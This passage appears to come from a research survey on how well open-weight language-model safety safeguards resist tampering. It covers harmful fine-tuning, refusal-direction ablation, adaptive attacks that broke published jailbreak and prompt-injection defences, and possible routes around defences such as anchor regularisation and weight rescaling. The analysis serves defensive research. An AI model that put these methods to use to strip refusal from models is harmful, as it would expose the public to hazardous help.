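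The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that safety-related curvature lies mostly in a few directions. In the original model, Guo and colleagues found that the strongest direction in each part of the network held on average 49% of the safety curvature they counted, compared with 27% of the curvature for the science quiz. Springer and colleagues focus on how unevenly the curvature is spread, while Guo and colleagues focus on its size before and after alignment. The studies also agree that a harmless starting direction offers little protection. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the Llama models still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

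Their results do show that flat geometry at release does not guarantee tamper resistance. Curvature describes the effect of small changes to the weights, and fine-tuning can change them too much for that description to hold. The fine-tuning in this study was fairly heavy, since the Llama models also lost 14 to 16 points on the MMLU test. LoRA did much less damage to refusal at 100 examples, but the damage grew at 5,000. Gentler methods prevent accidental damage, but a deliberate attacker can choose a harsher one.

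### Slowing down retraining

High curvature can also work in the defender's favour if it belongs to the attacker's training loss. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from a standard result about optimisation. In the favourable case of a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to come within ε of the minimum after about

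$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2L\,D^2}{\varepsilon}}$$

steps, where *D* is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum and *L* is the greatest curvature along the way. (This *L* is unrelated to the Lipschitz constant in *x*.) A defender could try to increase *D*, but a trained language model is already close to good weights for most tasks. Trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum is also impractical, because such traps are rare and hard to find. That leaves *L*. Multiplying it by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps in the formula by 100.

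The curvature depends on the singular values of the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues enlarge some of these values in a few layers and compensate elsewhere, so that the model's outputs stay the same. Training then diverges at ordinary step sizes, as it does for *a*·*b*·*x* with *a* = 1000. Much smaller steps would be stable, but below a certain size they have no useful effect.

They tested this on a version of Llama-3.1 8B from which an earlier method had removed knowledge of dangerous biology. Without the defence, retraining raised the model's score on a hazardous-knowledge test above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a strong enough version of the defence, every run diverged and the scores stayed near 20%. In a model with 20 billion parameters, some retraining runs succeeded against a weaker setting of the defence, but none succeeded against a stronger one.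 The defence changed scores on standard tests of general ability by at most about one point.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed adversary can undo a broad class of such methods, including their own, with overhead linear in model size. They therefore say the defence protects against accidental misuse and hinders less skilled attackers, but offers only limited security against determined ones.

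This defence is a counterexample to the idea, inferred from image classifiers, that resistance must use many directions. It alters 25 singular values in each of five layers without spreading the safeguard itself more widely. Like every known method, it provides only limited resistance.

### Basins and extra parameters

How far someone can move a model's weights without changing its behaviour depends heavily on the direction. Chen and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Up to a certain amount of noise, the models performed almost as well as before, and beyond it they quickly lost all their abilities. They call the region where performance holds up a basin. The safety basin of Qwen2.5 7B includes noise with a typical size of 0.003 per weight, which is a total distance of about 251 (0.003 × √(7 billion)). When they searched for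 the worst direction instead of using random noise, even the smallest movement they tried destroyed every ability.

A wide basin does provide some guarantee in all directions. If a model scores *q* on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when its weights carry noise of typical size σ, then after any further weight change of length *r* its average score under the same noise is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

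where Φ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. With σ = 0.003 and *q* = 0.9, the guaranteed score is 0.61 at *r* = 0.003 and practically zero at *r* = 0.015. Chen and colleagues list the guaranteed distance as 0.1, which is more than this formula supports with those values. Even 0.1 is tiny compared with the 26.9 that ten steps of harmful training covered.

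The basin's width for random changes is σ√*n*, where *n* is the number of parameters, but the guaranteed distance depends only on σ. With a hundred times as many parameters and the same noise per weight, the basin would be ten times as wide, while the guaranteed distance would stay the same.

Harmful training made the model unsafe after moving the weights only about a tenth of the basin's width, so it must have moved them in a much more damaging direction than random noise does. *AsFT* (2025) also finds that the weights can move much further along the line from the unaligned to the aligned model than along harmful directions before the model stops being safe.

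Larger models seem to have wider basins. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model had the narrowest basins, and the largest had basins nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-parameter model. They also widened the smallest model's basin about fivefold by adding random noise to its weights during fine-tuning. They suggest that this was easy because such models have more parameters than they need, but they tried it at only one size, so the result cannot confirm that explanation. Under heavy noise, the resulting model could still hold a basic conversation, but it then did no better than a model that had skipped pre-training, the first stage of training. Chen and colleagues expect better results from adding the noise during pre-training, but they lacked the computing resources to try.

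Extra parameters may help the attacker too. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further training tends to return aligned models to the behaviour they learned in pre-training, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises their theory as an elastic force that grows with the size of a dataset. The force from pre-training is much stronger than the force from alignment because pre-training uses vastly more data.

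The arithmetic behind adversarial images also applies to weights. Small coordinated changes add up, while random ones mostly cancel, so all else equal, a given change per weight can shift a sum further when it has more terms. This does not prove that large models are easier to tamper with, because real networks usually have smaller weights in wider layers. It does explain why resistance to random noise is such weak evidence of resistance to training.

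On this evidence, extra parameters can help both defenders and attackers. They make a model less sensitive to random changes and may leave a defender room to train for tolerance to noise. But they also give an attacker who retrains the model more directions to exploit, and larger models appear to revert more readily to their earlier behaviour. The studies that compare sizes use existing families of models or measure random noise, so they do not show which effect is larger under deliberate retraining. The fourth premise therefore cannot serve as a step in a proof. Developers can still use adversarial training, but they cannot treat the parameter count from the law of robustness as a requirement for tamper resistance.

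## Broken defences and how tamper resistance is tested

No theorem guarantees that a safeguard will survive tampering, so developers have to test it by attacking it. How much the test shows depends on how good the attack is. In image-classifier research, other researchers re-tested published defences with better attacks, and most of those defences failed.

### Three rounds of re-tests on image classifiers

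After early attempts to classify altered pictures correctly failed, researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detection methods from seven papers and got past all of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits. One detector, a second network trained to tell altered digits from real ones, caught 98% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker looked for changes that would fool both networks, the attack always succeeded, and the changes were only about a tenth larger than before. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack.

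The next re-test, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, though none came with a proof. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

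Most attacks depend on the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the model's error fastest. Suppose a classifier's score is its only input, *x*, it answers "cat" when the score is above zero, and an attacker can change *x* by up to 0.3. If *x* is 0.22, the attacker can lower it to −0.08 and reverse the answer. Now suppose the defender first rounds *x* to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to 0.22 leaves the rounded value at 0.2, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never changes *x*. Lowering *x* to −0.08 still reverses the answer, because −0.08 rounds to −0.1, but a test with this attack would miss that weakness. An attacker can find it by estimating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

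Rounding can also be a real defence if it leaves no damaging change within the limit. In Nakkiran's example with values of +1 and −1, rounding removes the attacker's change entirely.

One of the seven defences replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and 80% when it was combined with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the defence had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined network had been trained against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one. Other defences in the group obscured the gradient with random changes to the picture or a very long chain of calculations.

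Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that attacks that ignore the gradient do better than attacks that use it, and another is that an attacker who may change the picture by any amount still sometimes fails. Some developers then took the absence of these signs as proof that their defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case.

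By 2020, developers tested nearly every new defence with attacks that they called adaptive, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended network. The developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack worked against all thirteen. They reported every defence they chose, but they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for published defences in general.

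### What survived

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. The only other defence that withstood their tests was a variant of the same method, with weaker results.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof, also survived in a limited sense. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. A theorem gives a distance within which no change to the picture can alter that answer. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for noisy weights uses the same mathematics. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions a successful attack on certified defences, but its changes, though still hard to notice, are larger than the certified distance, so it does not contradict the theorem. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025),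 in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that certification often takes a lot of computation and that the robustness it can prove is well below the robustness that attacks suggest. They expect both problems to be worse for language models.

AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard, both from 2020, gave image researchers a common set of test images, limits on changes to them, and attacks, which makes it harder for developers to get a good score by choosing a weak attack. But if adaptive attacks have to be designed by hand for each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues concluded, a good score against a fixed set of attacks is only a minimum requirement.

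### The same mistakes with language models

Many developers of language-model defences went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, while the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Against two defences that only added instructions or markings to the prompt, known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues consider testing against fixed lists of known attacks worse than what image researchers were doing a decade earlier.

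One of the old checks is also hard to apply to prompts. An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a different picture, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues explain that automated attacks on prompts can fail even when changes are unlimited, because searching through possible wordings is difficult. A failed attack might therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

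The check also works for tampering. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so if an attack fails no matter how much fine-tuning it uses, the attack is probably flawed. For example, rescaling the weights made every retraining run diverge, but an attacker who knows about the rescaling can undo it.

Athalye and colleagues argued that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. That rule needs adjusting for tamper resistance, where a delay does count because the aim is to make tampering take more effort. But that effort should be measured for an attacker who understands the defence. Only the first attacker has to do the work, because everyone else can copy the altered model.

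### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR, their version of adversarial training for weights, withstood most attacks within a budget of 1,000 to 5,000 training steps. Qi and colleagues (2024) challenged such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Hossain and colleagues cite that paper as an example of researchers disputing or overturning conclusions drawn from unreliable tests. Casper and colleagues found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other groups test them. Step counts are also hard to compare, because one step can use more data than another and move the weights further.

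Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test different models and defences with the same attacks. They compared 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3 8B. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one alters its internal representation of the prompt. A judge model rated replies to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for specific and convincing help. For each model and fine-tuning attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, by no more than 10%.

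Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The released TAR model did best among the defended versions, with a worst score of 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the original Llama-3 8B. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, while the original refused 10%. But even before any attack, the TAR model got only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of that gap arose because it often ignored the required answer format, and its score rose to 24% when a judge accepted answers in any format. The higher refusal rate suggests that some of the resistance was real, but the defence also made the model much less capable.

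Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models. On the two chat models, four of the defences changed the average harm score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04. Two others left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, yet fine-tuning still made these models harmful. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

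The attack budget can almost entirely determine how well a defence does in a test. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data and tuned the defences against it, a defence called Booster lowered the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no defence in this comparison, tuned or untuned, got the harm score below 0.82.

Larger models were no harder to tamper with. In a smaller set of tests, harmful fine-tuning raised the score of Llama-3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. For Qwen3, the scores were 0.86 with 32 billion parameters and 0.81 with 8 billion. The smallest models appeared somewhat safer, but mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer. Nobody had trained the larger models to spread refusal over their extra capacity, so the tests do not show whether doing so would help.

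### INSEP

TamperBench's nine attacks did not include direction ablation. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues proposed in 2026, is a defence against that attack. It trains a model to make harmful and harmless prompts hard to tell apart along the usual refusal direction, the difference between their average activations, while the model continues to refuse. The quantity to reduce is the separability

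$$d=\frac{(m_{\text{harmful}}-m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}}+v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where each *m* is the average position of a group along the direction and each *v* is the variance around that average. In one layer of Llama-3.2 1B, the averages were 2.13 apart before training, and each group had a standard deviation of about 0.39. This gives a separability of 2.13² / (2 × 0.39²), or about 15. After 150 training steps, the gap was 0.09 and the standard deviation 1.33, for a separability of about 0.002.

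Each step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and selects the 64 of each that are easiest to separate. The method then recalculates the direction for the selected prompts and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce

$$\lambda_d\,\frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)}+\lambda_r R+\lambda_c C+\lambda_p P$$

Here *d* is the separability averaged over layers, and θ₀ is the original weights. *R* is small when the model keeps its original refusals, and *C* is small when it keeps its helpful answers. *P* is small when the model refuses a harmful request even though its reply begins with words of agreement. The λs set the weight of each term. Choosing the most separable prompts is a form of adversarial training, since the method looks for the cases that would give an attacker the clearest signal.

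Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of their five attacks edit refusal directions out of the weights, and the fifth makes the reply start with words of agreement. The overall score multiplies three numbers:

- one minus the average harm after an attack
- the lowest of three shares: coherent replies, replies that address the question, and harmless requests that the model does not refuse
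- the share of the original MMLU accuracy that remains, up to 1

INSEP averaged 0.799 over the eight models, compared with 0.563 for the next-best defence and 0.469 for no defence. The next-best defence was one of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues defeated with prompts.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B show why the score includes more than harm. ART and AMRA are two of the competing defences, and AMRA is designed to disguise the refusal signal.

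| | Average harm | Lowest of the three shares | MMLU accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.94 | 78% | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.94 | 78% | 0.61 |
| No defence | 0.50 | 0.95 | 78% | 0.47 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.53 | 66% | 0.42 |

AMRA would rank first on harm alone, but only about half of the model's replies addressed the question, so much of the apparent safety came from damage to the model. Another defence reduced harm on Llama-3.2 1B to 0.003 but made the model refuse 86% of harmless requests.

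### Whether INSEP hides a weakness

INSEP resembles the defences that hid gradients because it removes the signal that the usual attack needs. The model still refuses harmful requests, so its later layers must be getting a usable signal, and the activations do still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Llama-3.2 1B, the estimated refusal direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only 49% of the time, no better than chance. A different linear classifier, which also accounts for how the activations vary, ranked 99.9% of pairs correctly.

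An example of our own shows how refusal could pass the usual test and still be one-dimensional. Suppose that along some direction all harmless prompts are at 0, half of the harmful prompts are at +1 and the other half are at −1. Both groups average 0, so comparing averages does not distinguish them. A later layer could still recognise harmful prompts by their distance from 0, and removing this one direction would end refusal.

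Several results suggest that INSEP does more than this. Removing the better classifier's direction produced almost no harm (0.036). Brugere and colleagues think this direction reflects what a prompt is about rather than the decision to refuse. Removing a refusal direction calculated from a different set of prompts produced harm of 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model. An attack that calculates separate directions for different groups of harmful prompts would find the hidden direction in our example. It was the most effective attack on INSEP for four of the eight models, but it caused an average harm of only 0.11, compared with 0.42 without a defence.

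A modest change to the attack made it considerably more effective. INSEP trains on activations at the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could also use the four tokens before it, the worst harm on Llama-3.2 1B rose from about 0.15 to 0.33. Training on all five positions reduced it to 0.13. So the defence worked best at the positions it was trained on, and an attacker may find other places it does not cover.

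The most important test, which is missing, would search for a direction by trying to change the defended model's replies, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge this gap. All their attacks recalculate their directions on the defended model, and one also tunes the layer and strength of the edit, but none runs this search. The search does not compare averages, so making the averages equal would not necessarily stop it. If it found a few directions whose removal ended refusal, INSEP would have hidden the weakness, much as in the rounding example. If it found none, or if removing them ruined the model, INSEP's protection against this kind of attack would be real.

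Either result would apply only to ablation. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the harm score of Llama-3.2 1B was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. Brugere and colleagues note that none of the defences they compared did much better. They treat fine-tuning as a separate threat, but an attacker with the weights can choose either ablation or fine-tuning.

INSEP is also weak evidence that safeguards need many dimensions, because nobody has counted how many directions refusal uses after the training and the method barely changes the model's size.

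### Evidence that would support a high-dimensional defence

The work on extended-refusal training did not measure the safeguard's dimension before and after training. It also lacked a comparison model of the same size, trained on the same prompts without the step that spreads refusal out. A study would need both to show that a safeguard survives because it is high-dimensional.

The attacker should know how the defence works when searching the finished model for directions to remove. The same attack should succeed on an undefended model. It should also succeed on the defended model with a large enough budget, since otherwise the attack may be broken. The study should include fine-tuning at several learning rates or limit its claim to ablation. It should also report the result for the most successful attack, because an average can hide one attack that always works.

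A defended model that rambles or refuses everything can appear safe, as the Qwen2.5 results show. An attacked model can also appear dangerous even though it has lost much of its ability. When Hossain and colleagues set no limit on lost ability, their most harmful version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Testers therefore need to check coherence, ordinary refusals and general ability before and after the attack.

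The judge needs checking too. Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that judge models are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Hossain and colleagues scored the same replies with two judges, and the average score for the undefended Llama-3 8B after malicious attacks was 0.85 with one and 0.76 with the other. The general patterns were similar, but the 0.09 difference is larger than most of the gains from defences in their tests. A study should use at least two judges, compare a sample of their ratings with human ratings, and score refusal separately from the quality of the answer.

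Small test sets add more uncertainty. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 42% to 58%. They also found that one attack's success rate on the same model ranged from 71% to 85% under different reasonable software settings. The 17.5-point gap between the models trained on 8 and 16 refusal openings was measured on 40 questions, and we estimate that its standard error is about 11 points if the two results are independent. A convincing study would need several hundred prompts and several separately trained copies of each model.

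Finally, other researchers need access to the defended model. Tramèr and colleagues could re-test thirteen defences partly because the developers of all thirteen shared their code. Brugere and colleagues have not released their defended models, so anyone running the missing search would first have to train one.

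## Safeguards that do not need a high-dimensional encoding

If tamper-resistant safeguards must be high-dimensional, no low-dimensional safeguard should survive tampering. One clear exception would refute the claim, provided it survived an attacker who has the weights and can train them for as long as they like. The weight-rescaling defence came close, but an informed attacker can undo it. Three other defences are possible exceptions.

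### Holding the final hidden state in place

A model with billions of weights can usually produce almost the same behaviour with many different weight settings. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) argues that this redundancy defeats any defence that only limits how much fine-tuning changes the model. The paper tests this argument on Llama-3.1 8B.

In one experiment, the model was trained on 500 harmful examples with a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. Between steps 60 and 600, the weights stayed about 0.9 from those values, yet the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training on film reviews, without the penalty, moved the weights by more than 2. A penalty on changes to the activations in every layer failed in the same way. Between steps 120 and 480, the activations moved no further from those of the safe model, while the share of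 harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%.

Lu and colleagues also restricted the direction of training. They wrote the change to each weight matrix as *BA*ᵀ, where *A* is a fixed list of random numbers and training adjusts only the list *B*. They tried eight random choices of *A*, and each time the trained model answered more than 65% of harmful requests. The eight weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another. They conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space, so a defence that blocks some of them leaves many others.

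This last result is weaker than it sounds. If the attack covers the same matrices as their main experiments, we calculate that each trial still has the freedom to adjust about 1.4 million numbers. The weight changes are also nearly perpendicular automatically, because the cosine between two of them is the cosine between their *A* lists multiplied by the cosine between their *B* lists, and random lists of this length are always nearly perpendicular. Two attacks with perpendicular *A* lists and identical *B* lists would count as perpendicular but push the matrix's output along the same direction, so the eight attacks may all have suppressed refusal along one direction in the activations. The attacks do show that many different weight changes can remove refusal, so extra dimensions in the weights help the attacker here.

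Whatever route the attacker takes, the result has to pass through the final hidden state *h*, the last list of activations before the model chooses a token. The model can begin a harmful answer only if *h* gives the opening word a high enough score. Lu and colleagues' defence, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), holds *h* in place for a few harmful prompts, which they call anchors. The provider records *h* for each anchor in the safe model, then fine-tunes on the customer's data by minimising

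$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|h_\theta(x_k)-h_{\text{safe}}(x_k)\big\|^2$$

where *x*₁ to *x*_K are the anchors and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the main test, a customer submits up to 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and the provider trains on them for 20 passes. Across four tasks, the model then gave harmful answers to an average of 70.7% of harmful requests without a defence, 25.1% with the best competing defence and 5.7% with SBR using eight anchors. Performance on the customers' tasks was practically unchanged. A single anchor reduced harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6% on one task, and the defence still worked after 50 passes. When harmful examples made up 30% of the data, Llama with SBR gave harmful answers to 7.3% of harmful requests, and a Gemma model with SBR did so for 10.3%.

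The penalty's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. The rate of harmful answers was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2 of 32, and still 55.9% with it at layer 30. Lu and colleagues think the layers after the penalty rebuild the harmful answer, and that only a penalty at the last layer can prevent this.

One anchor can protect against many requests because harmful prompts produce similar final states. Their average squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless inputs. The harmless inputs were film reviews, which are easy to tell apart from questions about bombs, so the comparison provides little evidence about harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Still, SBR works because refusal is concentrated, which is a weakness according to the inference.

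An attacker who knew about the anchors might get around them. The anchor fixes the state at the end of the prompt, and that state directly determines only the first token of the reply. A customer could submit examples that open with the usual refusal and then give the harmful answer. Lu and colleagues tried more harmful data, longer training and a hidden trigger word, but all these attacks used ordinary harmful replies.

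The more basic limit is that SBR assumes a weaker adversary than open-weight models face. It is a defence for fine-tuning services, where the provider runs the training, and it shows that such a service can preserve refusal without spreading it over more dimensions. It does not protect released weights, because the penalty exists only in the training procedure and anyone who downloads the model can train with λ set to zero.

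### Strengthening a few directions

A developer can apply LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, before releasing a model, and it needs no cooperation from whoever trains the model next. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, start from the weights before and after safety training. For each weight matrix they take the difference, Δ*W*, and split it into pieces, one for each singular value. They then add an extra helping of the *k* strongest pieces:

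$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{before}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

With α = 1.25, the strongest pieces become 2.25 times as large and the others stay as they were. The method involves no training.

Perin and colleagues set *k* to the smallest number of pieces that made the original model as safe as the fully aligned one. For a Llama-2 7B model they had aligned with 65,600 examples, six of the roughly 4,000 pieces in each matrix were enough. By our count, these pieces take about 15 million numbers to store, or 0.2% of the model. The ten strongest pieces made up only about 15% of the squared size of the weight change, so safety training had moved the weights in many directions, very few of which were needed to stop harmful answers.

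The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that the model fully answered after fine-tuning, according to a GPT-4o mini judge.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples that teach absolute obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

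The model could still learn new tasks. Its accuracy on mathematics after fine-tuning was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without.

LoX makes the safety change more concentrated. In the earlier matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, raising only the first to 22.5 lowers the stable rank from 1.03 to 1.006. Enlarging the top pieces of any matrix by a common factor lowers its stable rank if the matrix also has weaker pieces. So in these tests refusal became harder to remove while the weight change behind it became effectively lower-dimensional.

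The number of directions matters somewhat. Perin and colleagues repeated the obedience attack with different values of *k* and α, and averaged three runs for each.

| Pieces strengthened per matrix | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.6% | 93.6% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 77.0% | 54.6% | 7.3% | 37.6% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All | 51.0% | 85.7% | 84.7% | not tested |

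At the weakest setting, strengthening more pieces helped steadily, although the same α changes the weights more when it applies to more pieces. The best result came from strengthening 100 pieces at α = 1, which is more than the minimum of six but a small fraction of the total. Strengthening every piece soon damaged the model, and at α = 1.25 it wrote nonsense. The results are also noisy, since with six pieces at α = 1.25 the attack succeeded on 12%, 38% and 77% of requests in the three runs.

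Perin and colleagues explain the improvement with a map of how often the model gives harmful answers across a two-dimensional slice of weight space. The aligned model sits in a narrow safe region, and LoX moves it into a wider, flatter one. The greater distance from the edge could by itself explain the benefit, since the same amount of fine-tuning would no longer reach the unsafe region. If so, an attacker would only need to train for longer, or find a shorter path to the unsafe region in one of the billions of directions the map doesn't show.

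The evidence does not rule this out, because the harmful attacks were very short. We calculate from the batch sizes that the attack with 100 harmful examples ran for 100 steps and the obedience attack for 20, far below the budget that Tamirisa and colleagues set. The tests of LoX also used far fewer attack settings than Hossain and colleagues used in TamperBench. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and placed LoX among those that protect only a limited region around the released weights. It did not test LoX, but it ran 72 attacks on six other defences, each with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and every model became more harmful than it had been at release.

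LoX has other weaknesses. Before any fine-tuning, it lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the Llama model had received only about a third as much safety training, LoX raised the obedience attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. For a Mistral model aligned with 65,600 examples, it reduced harmful answers after training on Alpaca only from 69% to 66%. All the attacks used fine-tuning. A safety change concentrated in a few directions might be easier to remove by editing the weights, so LoX should be tested against that as well.

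LoX made a safeguard withstand light fine-tuning by strengthening a few directions, so a safeguard can become more resistant without being more spread out. Resisting a determined attacker may still require a more spread-out safeguard, because LoX has not withstood one.

### Leaving the knowledge out

SBR and LoX both try to keep a model from using what it knows. The alternative is to keep it from learning the dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of them first removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small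 classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of research papers on the missing topics, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

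O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large budget. The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle would be finding good data, since the hazardous-knowledge benchmarks and datasets they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering no longer protects a model if the attacker supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant paper well when the prompt included its summary. O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this by adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. But no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the summary in the prompt. A person who already has the right paper may not gain much from a model that can read it, so this failure matters most when the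 model has skills the person lacks.

*Deep Ignorance* filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so the question of how many dimensions a safeguard needs does not arise. The filtered model has no refusal mechanism guarding dangerous knowledge, so there is no direction to ablate and no mechanism to spread across more dimensions. An attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, and the difficulty depends on how quickly the model learns it.

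A model can lack knowledge and still learn it almost at once. Rosati and colleagues give an example in which the input *X* is +1 or −1, the correct label equals *X*, and the model outputs *a* × *X*. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0, its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the label. But the squared-error loss is ½(*a* − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct. One step is enough because the input already contains everything needed for the task. Similarly, a language model that has learned ordinary biology may need only a few more facts.

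### Later tests of filtering

Two studies from 2026 also tested data filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed either individual medical words and phrases or whole documents from the training data. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only a 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with words and phrases removed. It needed about a 30th to match a model trained with whole documents removed, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*.

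Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much data as undoing RMU, a standard method for suppressing knowledge after training, while undoing document removal took 1.5 times as much. This supports the claim that filtering is harder to undo than suppression after training, but for whole documents the advantage is much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues found.

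*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found a less encouraging result with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. It filtered out a fifth of the training text, and the largest model then needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with one trained on unfiltered text. That is about 3,000 times fewer than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. *DETER* measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers, and this may improve quickly as the model picks up their style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested its models with questions. *DETER* also chose the fastest learning rate for every model.

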